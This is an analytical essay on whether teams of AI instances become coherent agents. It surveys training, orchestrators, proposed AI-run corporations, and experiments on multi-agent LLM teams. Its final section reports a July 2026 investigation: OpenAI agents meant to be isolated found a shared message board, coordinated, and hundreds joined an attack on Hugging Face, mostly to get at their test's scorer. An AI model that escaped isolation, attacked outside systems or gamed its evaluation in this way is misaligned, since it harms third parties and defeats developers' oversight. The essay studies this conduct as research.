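Developers can act on a contradiction before it ruins a task. Cursor did this when it redesigned its swarm's software, and Carlini did it when he changed how his sixteen instances found bugs to work on. In both cases the developer judged the team's work and changed the instances' environment without changing the model.

A developer can fix only what someone notices, though. Version-control software counts colliding edits, not incompatible beliefs or designs.

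Zhang calls the software around a model its *harness*. The harness builds the model's prompts and determines which actions the model can take, and it normally stays fixed while training changes the weights. Zhang argues that training through a different harness produces, in practice, a different policy. Coordination habits that a model learned with one message board may therefore not carry over to another.

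Better software can also reduce what instances learn from training. Suppose the shop's software blocks every deletion that conflicts with a note. An instance that never reads the notes then earns nearly the same reward as one that always does, so training barely favours reading them. The block makes the system more coherent, but its instances may learn less about avoiding contradictions.

### An orchestrator that reads both reports

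An orchestrator can repair a contradiction while the job is running. If its subagents send conflicting reports about deleting the price column, it can ask them for evidence and settle the question. It doesn't need an outside score to do this, because it responds directly to the contradiction.

The orchestrator can notice a contradiction between subagents only if both sides of it reach its context window. The database subagent may report "column removed" and the checkout subagent "checkout updated". Both reports are true, but neither includes the judgement behind the work. Asking subagents for reasons as well as results would reveal more conflicts, but it would take up more of the orchestrator's context.

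The orchestrator also has to decide how long to pursue a disagreement. Zhang found no method, up to May 2026, that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The systems surveyed stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside signal showed that the answer was right. Without such training, an orchestrator may drop an important conflict or keep investigating a trivial one.

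### How competition might make an AI-run company coherent

Arbel and colleagues expect competition to do similar work without anyone designing the result. They propose a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI with goals needs resources to achieve them. Above all it needs computing power, without which it cannot run.
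2. AIs will hold these resources through A-corps. To spend an A-corp's money, an AI needs the corporation's secret digital key or a limited permission from someone who has the key.
3. The law treats every act carried out with the key as the A-corp's own. If a keyholder gives full control to an AI that then misuses it, the keyholder has no legal remedy.
4. Keyholders therefore have a strong incentive to give broad powers only to AIs that share their goals.
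5. Keyholders will sometimes choose badly. An A-corp whose managers have conflicting goals will waste its resources, lose to its competitors and eventually be unable to pay for computing power.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that each surviving A-corp will act like one agent with coherent goals. The first four premises of their argument are about incentives, and the fifth adds selection, which covers cases where incentives fail.

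The waste in the fifth premise comes from a race to spend. Suppose two managers with opposed goals can both draw freely on $100. If both wait, the money grows to $120 and each gets $60. If only one spends now, it gets $100 and the other gets nothing. If both spend now, each gets $50. Each manager does better by spending now, whatever the other does, so both do, and together they get $20 less than if they had waited.

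The argument holds even if the members of an A-corp disagree. In one of Arbel and colleagues' examples, the instance of Claude that holds the key has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another instance wants to book one to Copenhagen. The keyholder can let the second instance research cars to the airport and nothing more. An A-corp can even pay an AI whose goals are quite different by letting it spend a small share of the resources as it likes. In both cases, the A-corp acts on the keyholder's goals.

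A corporation's assets determine how well it does in competition. Doing poorly first changes who has which permissions, and eventually which corporations still exist. Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to affect the AIs. Developers would build models less likely to ruin an A-corp, and users would learn which models managed one well. Instances that cared about their A-corp would make it more efficient, so an instance might come to treat the corporation's survival as its own.

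The incentives depend on keyholders being able to tell who shares their goals, which Arbel and colleagues admit will often be hard. Selection is supposed to make up for keyholders' mistakes, but A-corps are only a proposal, so nobody has observed whether it does. The argument is also only about goals, so an A-corp could pursue one goal throughout and still give inconsistent probabilities, as long as the inconsistency did it little harm.

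### Alchian's travellers

The economist Armen Alchian made the classic case for selection among firms in 1950. Economists had assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that no firm knows enough about the future to do so. Alchian replied that economists could often predict which kinds of firm would survive without assuming that any had planned well. Firms that make a profit survive, whether through foresight or luck, and other firms copy what seems to have worked.

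He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road are still driving. An observer might think them wise, although they chose no more carefully than those who ran out of fuel.

The same reasoning could apply to AI systems. Suppose a thousand companies arrange their instances in different ways, and the arrangements that let instances contradict each other lose money. The remaining systems would be more coherent on average, even if no instance or developer had aimed for that.

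But in Alchian's account, a company can survive without making the largest profit possible, as long as it makes a profit and keeps up with its competitors. It can therefore keep any contradiction that leaves it profitable and competitive.

### Contradictions too cheap to matter

Suppose two competing A-corps differ only in coherence. The coherent one grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 9% because of its own contradictions. After ten years, the coherent one is only about 10% larger, and both are still in business. If the checks that keep it coherent reduce its growth by two percentage points, it grows by 8% a year and falls behind, so selection would favour the less coherent company.

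Training can select for smaller differences in performance than bankruptcy can, because it compares many attempts at the same task. It can establish a habit that raises the success rate by one percentage point long before a market would drive out firms that lacked it. Losses from inconsistency can also grow with a system's responsibilities. An inconsistent rule for rounding prices costs little in a small shop but a great deal in a payment system that handles millions of sales. Pressure towards coherence can therefore remove more inconsistencies than Alchian's argument suggests, but not contradictions that never affect a result.

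### Agreement is not the only remedy

A lock on the pricing file would stop the two rounding instances from rewriting each other's code, even if each still preferred its own method. Separate budgets would similarly stop the two managers from racing to spend, though their goals would be as opposed as before. If each could draw on only its own $50, neither could take the other's share, and each would gain by waiting until its share had grown to $60.

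This is a serious objection to the claim that competition will unify the beliefs or aims inside a system. It is weaker against the claim that competition makes the system's actions consistent, since the lock and the separate budgets both do that. Even Arbel and colleagues' mechanism relies on it when a keyholder gives narrow permissions to AIs with other goals.

Instances in charge of separate parts can still break each other's work, and someone has to draw new boundaries whenever a task crosses the old ones. Where tasks change often, giving the instances the same information and goals may take less work than redrawing the boundaries each time.

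### When sharing less pays

Sharing also takes time and tokens. Suppose each of the shop's four instances uses 2,000 tokens per job to read the others' notes, for a total of 8,000, and repairing a contradiction takes 100,000. Even if reading the notes prevented every contradiction, it would save tokens only if more than 8% of jobs would otherwise have had one. Below that rate, the shop would use fewer tokens by accepting contradictions and repairing them.

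Ruan and colleagues warn against sharing so much that contexts fill with noise or so little that critical information is left out. In their design, the orchestrator selects what each subagent receives, so the subagents never share a complete picture.

Agents can also put far more effort into coordination than the conflict it prevents would justify. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. The appointment ruled out a conflict over the bone meal, but such a conflict could at worst have wasted that one piece.

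The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much is lost by working in parallel. He uses an economists' model in which $N$ workers make progress $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one. With $\lambda=1$ nothing is lost, and lower values mean the workers get in each other's way. According to Understanding AI, Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so 100 agents would be about 10 to 25 times as fast as one. He thinks human teams do about as well. The estimate covers every kind of inefficiency, so it does not show how much of the loss better sharing could recover.

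The effort of resolving contradictions limits the pressure towards coherence but does not remove it. A system, like a single agent, should resolve a contradiction when the harm from keeping it outweighs the effort of removing it. More contradictions would be worth resolving if communication took less effort or if training taught instances what was worth saying.

### Firms with several aims

Human firms are a reason not to expect selection to produce full coherence. Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that a firm is a coalition whose members want different things, and that it rarely settles their conflicts fully. It may keep production steady for a while, then turn to satisfying customers, and never decide how much of one it would give up for the other. Firms can tolerate this because they usually have slack, meaning more resources than they need to keep their members from leaving.

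AI systems might face stronger selection than firms do. A company can copy a competitor's culture only roughly, while a developer can copy a set of prompts, permissions and weights exactly, so good arrangements could spread faster. But a developer with plenty of money can run a wasteful swarm for years, so spare resources could protect AI systems from selection, as they can protect firms.

Conflicting aims may also be useful, as in the team of rivals whose critics could reject any work. Competition should then favour systems that keep the conflict and have a good procedure for settling it. Such a system could still act coherently even though its parts had opposing aims.

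### Where the pressure ends up

The processes differ most in what they change. The table leaves out training by imitation, which scores resemblance to an example.

| Process | What the score measures | What changes | When a contradiction matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with frozen subagents | The team's result | The orchestrator's weights | When it spoils or delays the result |
| Joint training on a team reward | The team's result | The weights of every instance | When it spoils the result |
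| Editing the orchestrator's instructions | The team's result and its cost | Text that one instance reads | When it spoils the result or wastes work |
| Repair by developers | The product and any conflicts they track | Software, instructions and shared notes | When a developer notices it |
| Repair by an orchestrator | The reports it reads | Plans and shared notes | When both sides reach its context |
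| Competition between A-corps | The corporation's assets | Permissions, then which corporations survive | When it costs too much compared with competitors' mistakes |

None of the rows involves scoring an instance for coherent beliefs. This supports a limited version of the claim that pressure moves from the instance to the system. When instances share the consequences of their actions, and something that outlasts them changes in response, the system's actions will tend to lose the contradictions that are worse to keep than to remove. The instances themselves are under pressure only to the extent that this response changes them.

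In this version of the claim, the word "moves" can be misleading. If the subagents are frozen, the pressure changes the orchestrator and leaves them as they were, whereas joint training changes the weights that every instance shares. In either case, the claim does not imply that the system will come to have a single probability for every event or a utility function that ranks every option.

### What an instance would be like on its own

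The claim implies that testing an instance alone can give a poor idea of the system it came from. The clearest case is a frozen subagent. Training the orchestrator doesn't change the subagent's weights, so the subagent will score no better on a coherence test, however much the system has improved.

An instance trained jointly with others will probably keep its team habits when it works alone. It might look for a colleague's notes when there are none, or stop to report a finding that nobody will read. Its answers in separate sessions will probably become more consistent mainly on the kinds of questions where contradictions harmed its teams during training. On other questions, it could be as incoherent as before.

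An instance trained as part of a group might look worse when tested alone than one trained alone. Suppose the right estimate of the probability that a deletion will cause trouble is 0.5, and an orchestrator averages the estimates of an optimistic coder, which says 0.3, and a suspicious reviewer, which says 0.7. The average is correct, so a reward based on it gives neither instance a reason to change, but the reviewer would look badly calibrated if tested alone. Copies with identical instructions would share too many errors to cancel each other out this way, but copies with different roles could.

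To test the claim, researchers could ask linked questions, like those about stock returns, whose answers should fit together. They would put the questions to separate sessions of a model and to a whole system with its log and software, before and after training the model in teams. A second copy of the model would get the same amount of training alone. If pressure acts mainly on the system, team training should improve the system's answers more than those of the separate sessions, especially where training had penalized contradictions. If the separate sessions improved just as much, and solo training worked equally well, there would be little reason to think that the pressure had moved to the system. Researchers could then remove the log and software. If the old contradictions came back, the coherence had depended on those parts of the system.

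## What experiments on teams of language models show

Most experiments on teams of language models record whether the team finishes a task. This is weak evidence about unity or coherence, because a team can succeed while its members hold contradictory beliefs, and a coherent agent can fail. Some studies measure how members' behaviour fits together or count contradictions during the task. None of the studies below measured a team's coherence before and after training, so they provide only indirect evidence about how training pressure affects coherence.

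### Ten instances guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs of unity in a guessing game. Ten instances of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the instances learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see each other's guesses or send messages, and they did not know how many instances were in the group.

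A version with two instances and a target of 50 shows why the game is hard. Both guess 20, learn that the total is too low and move up to 30. The total is now too high, so both go back to 20, and they can repeat this forever. If one had stayed at 20 while the other moved to 30, they would have hit the target. A group therefore does better when its members behave differently in complementary ways.

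Riedl wanted to know whether the group's behaviour carried information that its members' behaviour, taken singly, did not. Two coin tosses are a simple case. Seeing one coin is no help in telling whether the two match, but seeing both settles it. Information theorists call this kind of information *synergy*, and they call information that several parts each carry *redundancy*. One of Riedl's measures is

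$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is how far instance $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target, and $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $S$ is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. The measure is conservative, because it subtracts redundant information once for every member that carries it.

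Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each instance a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. After correction for statistical bias, the typical score was above zero with all three prompts. This result depends on pooling many groups. When the groups were tested individually, only about 3.5% passed a significance test that 5% should pass by chance.

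The third prompt changed how the groups behaved. Riedl measured how well the guesses of any three instances together predicted the group's next error. The guesses had almost no predictive value with the first two prompts but clearly had some with the third. With the third prompt, the instances also developed more distinct and lasting habits, such as guessing consistently high or low. But the guesses of three instances predicted the error hardly better than those of the best pair among them, so most of the predictive information was in pairs.

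Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a mere aggregate into an integrated collective, but this does not establish that the collective is one agent. The measures show that the members' actions fit together. List's account of group agency also requires beliefs and aims that belong to the group and guide what it does. Riedl notes that even very simple systems can show synergy. The third prompt did not make the groups significantly more successful. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two together did, which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions.

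The study used one task, and the instances shared no memory except the feedback, so it is at most a starting point for understanding systems that keep a common log. In repeats with other models, instances of the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with feedback that depended on the other instances' strategies. A common log might solve this problem, because a shared plan would have given the instances less to work out.

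### One budget for a single agent or a team

Anthropic found that a team did 90.2% better than a single agent, but the team also used far more tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this difference in token use by giving single agents and teams the same average budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Its nine models go up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't cover today's strongest systems.

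The teams had four designs. In an independent team, the instances worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator, a decentralised team had peers that debated, and a hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let peers message each other.

| Test | Single agent's success rate | Teams' results relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
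| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% if independent, −19% with an orchestrator |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one instance can read regulatory filings while another reads the news, but planning in Minecraft does not suit a team. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one instance, had a second instance check an inventory that all of them could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Only the third instance's work was needed, and the messages between them used up the budget.

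On web research, the centralised team did only 0.2% better than the single agent. Anthropic's research system had the same basic design, so this result supports the suspicion that much of that system's gain came from using more tokens, although the models and the test were different.

The best-supported statistical finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's instances. For a fixed set of tasks, better models should therefore reduce the benefit of teams. In practice, developers move on to harder tasks as models improve, so teams may remain useful. Kim and colleagues' statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, but it explained only about 40% of the variation in success.

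Teams led by an orchestrator scored higher than groups of debating peers on some tasks and lower on others. The designs that look most like a single agent therefore did not consistently perform better.

### Contradictions and errors inside a team

Kim and colleagues also counted logical contradictions, in which an agent asserts and denies the same thing or draws a conclusion that conflicts with its own premises. The rate was 12.3 to 18.7% for single agents and 16.8% for independent teams. It fell to 11.5% when peers debated and to 9.1% with an orchestrator. This is some of the best evidence that having one instance read the others' reports can make a system's output more consistent.

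A second measure compared statements by different agents. In a typical successful attempt, 2.3% of the text contradicted something another agent had written, compared with 8.1% in a typical failure. If contradictions cause failures, training on success should discourage them, which is the mechanism proposed in the argument about pressure. But hard tasks may produce both failures and contradictions. The detection method is also doubtful, since it treated pairs of statements as contradictory if their meanings scored as very dissimilar. Many such measures score "The column is safe to delete" and "the column is unsafe to delete" as nearly identical, so the method could miss real contradictions like this one and count statements about unrelated matters as contradictory.

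The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, which was 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised teams. These figures estimate, from transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. Error amplification no longer predicted performance once the analysis took other features of a team into account.

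An orchestrator seems to contain mistakes better than a loose group does. Huang and colleagues planted faulty agents in teams, according to a literature review by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, and performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. More channels of communication do not always make a team safer. In Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams, which combined an orchestrator with messages between peers, 12.4% of errors or attempts involved a coordination failure such as a misread message, compared with 1.8% in teams with an orchestrator alone.

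Teams of language models can fail for reasons other than disagreement. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure from a close study of 150 transcripts, then built a collection of more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the result. Making the instances' beliefs agree would mainly help with misalignment, since a team whose members all accept the same wrong result would still fail for lack of a check.

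In Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' team of rivals, critics check the work. In 130 of the 522 sessions with users, the work passed every critic the first time. The critics demanded changes in the other 392, and 351 of those sessions, just under 90%, ended with work that the user did not reject. The overall success rate of 92.1% also counts the 130 sessions in which there was nothing to catch. Nobody measured how often critics rejected work that was already correct.

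The company also ran a small comparison in which a system had to match nine invoices against a list of expenses and find a $40 discrepancy. A single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was equally confident in all of them. The team succeeded in 18 of 20. With so few attempts, luck could account for the difference (Fisher's exact test gives $p\approx0.14$). Asking the single agent to verify its answers made its results worse, because it changed 3 of 5 correct answers.

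This system does not test whether vetoes can give a team incomplete preferences, as they can for the committee in the pizza example. Its critics each checked a different kind of work, such as code or charts, so they never disagreed and had no occasion to block each other's preferred option.

### What averaging removes

A simpler kind of team gives several instances the same question and averages their answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this as part of a larger investigation into how AI systems fail. They divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

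$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if it gives a different wrong answer every time. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, a group of $E$ answers had about $1/E$ of the variance of a single answer and the same bias. For example, if a single answer had a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, its error-incoherence would be 90%. Averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to about 0.003 and the error-incoherence to 22%, but the bias would remain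 because averaging does not remove shared errors.

In this sense, a group of instances can be more coherent than any one of them. But this sense is weaker than coherence in expected utility theory, because a system can be perfectly repeatable and still contradict itself. For example, its probabilities for a claim and its negation might always add up to 1.2, or its preferences might always form the same cycle. A trader can exploit either system, and averaging would make the trader's profit more reliable.

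Conversely, a system that tosses a coin between two equally good hosting contracts varies from day to day without violating any axiom. Error-incoherence can also rise when a model's bias and variance both fall. A squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 give an error-incoherence of 25%. If training reduces these to 0.01 and 0.04, error-incoherence rises to 80%.

Random differences between instances matter in a multi-instance system because they can produce contradictions that no single instance would hold for long. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more variable, or "incoherent", as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every setting they tested. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which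 are all old now, so the trend may not hold for models trained on much longer tasks.

They also warn that averaging is often impractical once a system acts in the world, because the system cannot reset the world and try again. Its instances can avoid this problem by voting before each action.

### A million votes

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrated voting before each action on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps would fail on average after about 100 steps.

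The method divided the task into the smallest possible steps and had instances vote on each one. It also discarded answers that showed warning signs, to reduce mistakes that several voters might share. The system completed more than a million steps without an error.

A calculation shows why voting can have such a large effect. Suppose each voter is wrong on 1% of steps, independently of the others, and the majority decides. With three voters, the majority is wrong on about 3 steps in 10,000, or roughly 300 in a million. With nine voters, it is wrong about once in 80 million steps, so a million-step run has about a 99% chance of having no errors. These figures depend on the voters' errors being independent. If most voters were wrong together on one step in 100,000, the run would contain about ten errors however many instances voted.

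The result shows that a system can act consistently over a very long task even when each instance deals with only a tiny part of it. Over a million actions fitted into a single plan. But the consistency came from how the designers had divided the puzzle, and each step had an answer that did not depend on anyone's preferences. The shop's instances also have to decide what the steps are and which outcomes are worth more, and voting on the next move does not help them decide either.

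### When larger groups split into camps

Instances that talk to each other do not stay independent in their errors, so adding more of them to a vote may not keep improving the answer. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied how beliefs spread in groups of up to 128 instances. A program picks one of 28 national flags and shows each instance a private piece, about a sixteenth of the flag. The instances then exchange guesses and reasons in pairs, remember up to eight messages, and try to name the country.

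In groups made up of GPT-4o, average accuracy was highest with 16 instances and then declined. The kind of failure changed too.

| Instances | Agreement on the right country | Agreement on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser definitions of agreement and of a camp. The remaining runs ended with guesses scattered over several countries. With about 40 runs for each size, small differences between rows could be noise, but the shift from agreement on a wrong answer to lasting division is clear.

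Pavlova and Tanaka explain the pattern with a simple model. Some pieces of a flag point to the right country and some to a rival whose flag looks similar, while others are ambiguous. An instance with a telling piece keeps its view, and an instance with an ambiguous piece copies what it hears. If a piece points to the right country with probability $a_T$ and to the rival with probability $a_R$, the chances that a group of $N$ contains nobody with such a piece are

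$$(1-a_T)^N \quad\text{and}\quad (1-a_R)^N.$$

With $a_T=0.29$ and $a_R=0.16$, which are close to values used in the paper, a group of four has a 25% chance of having no instance with evidence for the truth, in which case it may settle on a wrong answer by copying. With 16 instances, that chance is well below 1%. With 64, the group almost certainly contains some holders of each kind of evidence. Neither side can convert the other, and each keeps winning over some of the instances in between.

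The model is more of an illustration than a confirmed theory. Pavlova and Tanaka made the copiers lean towards the truth because this fitted the observed trends. The model also produces no peak in accuracy for a fixed mix of evidence. A peak appears only after averaging over the mixes measured in the actual runs, and then at 32 instances instead of 16.

A split group can be coherent without being unified. Suppose 60% of a group names France and 40% names Peru. If the software reports these shares as probabilities, they obey the rules of probability, so the group need not be incoherent. But it has no belief that guides all its members. If the group had to book a flight to the country in question, some instances would look for flights to Paris and others for flights to Lima. A manager that read all the reports and made the final choice would give the system an answer to act on, and the experiment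 included such managers. With the same observers in groups of eight, a GPT-5.4 manager was right 57% of the time and a GPT-4o manager about 48%.

Accuracy also depends on how much weight instances give each other's reports. When every instance in a group of eight could see all the current guesses, stronger instructions to take those guesses seriously raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When instances talked only in pairs, the strongest instruction did not produce the highest accuracy, because it made them too ready to copy a mistaken partner. The effect of other instances' messages also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to abandon even decisive evidence of its own once its memory filled up with messages naming another country, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept relying on theirs.

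Corrections also have less effect in larger groups. Pavlova and Tanaka gave one in eight instances a highly informative piece in place of its own. This raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in a group of eight but by only 17 in a group of 128. If real systems behave similarly, correcting the same fraction of instances will change the whole system less as it grows. A shared rule file that every instance reads at the start should work better, but the game did not include one.

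Groups can also divide over something irrelevant to the task. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents learned which family of models they and their peers belonged to. They shared a group objective and had no reward for favouring their own family, but their interactions still split along family lines. The labelled groups needed more rounds and more tokens to reach a decision, and they succeeded less often. The labels seem to have caused the harm, because mixing models can be useful. In the flag game, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were more accurate than teams of either alone.

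The amount of discussion grows with size too. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns $T$ in a team of $n$ instances followed

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

A single agent took about 7 turns. The formula predicts about 69 for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, so under a fixed token budget each instance soon has little left for its own reasoning. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with up to nine instances, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. This fits Toby Ord's estimate of the losses from working in parallel, but Ord allows the total budget to grow, so his agents can keep contributing when Kim and colleagues' teams would run out of tokens.

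### A test of the whole against its parts

None of these studies compares a whole system with its instances on whether preferences are transitive or probabilities add up. Heng's experiment with a shared budget of commands comes closest, but it tested whether a team kept to a limit, not whether its beliefs or preferences were consistent. Andrews and Sarkar, like Ajayi and colleagues, tested models individually.

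Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the earlier proposal for testing the effects of team training, without doing any training. They could give four instances of one model different documents about the same shop, then ask the system linked questions over many separate jobs. Some questions would ask how likely the new payment page is to be finished this week, next week, and at any point in the two weeks. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. Other questions would ask the system to choose between two hosting companies, covering every pair on a list.

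They would put the same questions to five arrangements:

1. one instance at a time, in separate sessions, with only its own documents
2. the same instances, with software that averages their probabilities and counts their votes
3. the full system, with its orchestrator and shared log
4. the full system, with the log emptied after every job
5. a single instance with all the documents in one context window

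Kim and colleagues' results show why all five arrangements should have the same total number of tokens. For probabilities, the researchers could use Andrews and Sarkar's formula to calculate the profit a trader could guarantee from each arrangement's answers. For preferences, they could count how many sets of three options produce a cycle. Random choices produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular.

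Noise alone can produce cycles. If a system really ranks A above B above C but makes each choice correctly only 90% of the time, its choices will look circular in 9% of sets of three options. The researchers would therefore have to repeat every question and check whether the cycle remains when they use the system's most frequent choice for each pair. This would separate the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured from preferences that are circular in the stricter sense.

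An instance that reads "we put this week at 0.3" in the log can make its next answer fit without thinking about the payment page at all. The system would still be coherent, since a trader could no longer exploit it, but its answers might depend on which question came first. The researchers could detect this by asking the questions in different orders. They should also include questions with known answers, because a system's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with each other and still all be wrong.

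As in the earlier test, if contradictions returned when the log was empty, that would show that the system's coherence depended on the log. If the single instance with all the documents did as well as the full system, the benefit would come from having the information in one place, and several instances would add nothing to coherence. The system might also do worse than its members, as voting theory allows. In that case, a developer who had found each instance consistent would have learned very little about the product.

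## The agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Researchers designed the teams in the experiments above. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from each other found a common message board, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had given them roles or asked them to form a group, so the episode offers some evidence of how instances use a shared memory that no developer planned.

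Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the episode for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research nonprofit, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Each agent was one instance with its own task and budget. About 95% ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all had tasks from the same cybersecurity test, and the task was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in that test.

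Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They warn that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Such exaggeration would make the group look more like one agent than it was. OpenAI could also redact confidential details and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

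### A coordinator, its successor and their rules

From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841 and was looking for help with its task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and took the name PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). The first agent sent it a file of notes and decided that the new agent could take over the research.

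The successor became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Its share was closer to a fifth on 9 July but fell to about a twentieth by 11 July, when other coordinators were busier. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work passed down from PHASEONE[big]. That is a lot of influence for one agent, but most assignments started elsewhere, so the group never had a single orchestrator.

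The agents also developed rules for shared resources, using the words HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the file because only the owner was supposed to write to it. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

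The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, and went ahead when none of them answered. Another issued a HOLD and then found its work overwritten anyway.

The board outlasted many of the agents that wrote to it. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. By then, all eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The messages remained, and a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of its conventions. One agent, still running after a reset to an earlier state, came across messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

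### Agents that risked their own tasks

The most striking evidence for a single agent is what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, in which an agent accepted a high chance of failing its own task to produce information that only the others could use. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but other agents urged it on, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another reasoned that "we should obey collective", then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. The second agent seems to have given in, though the investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

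Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, saw "rational sacrifice" for the greater good in such cases, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). But the sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Recruiters sought agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chance of passing. The agent with the large budget also thought its own prospects might be close to zero.

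An agent called 49903 behaved differently. It had proposed a kind of experiment that put the agent running it at risk, and several other agents tried it. When its own run was about to end, 49903 judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn, and withdrew. If the group's aim had fully replaced the agents' own aims, 49903 would have had no reason to give its task that much weight.

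The other main evidence is how many agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have joined only briefly. Of all 1,200 agents, some of which had stopped by then, about 700 took part.

Nine out of ten agents can also turn to the same project because each expects to benefit from it. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

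| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scorer | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

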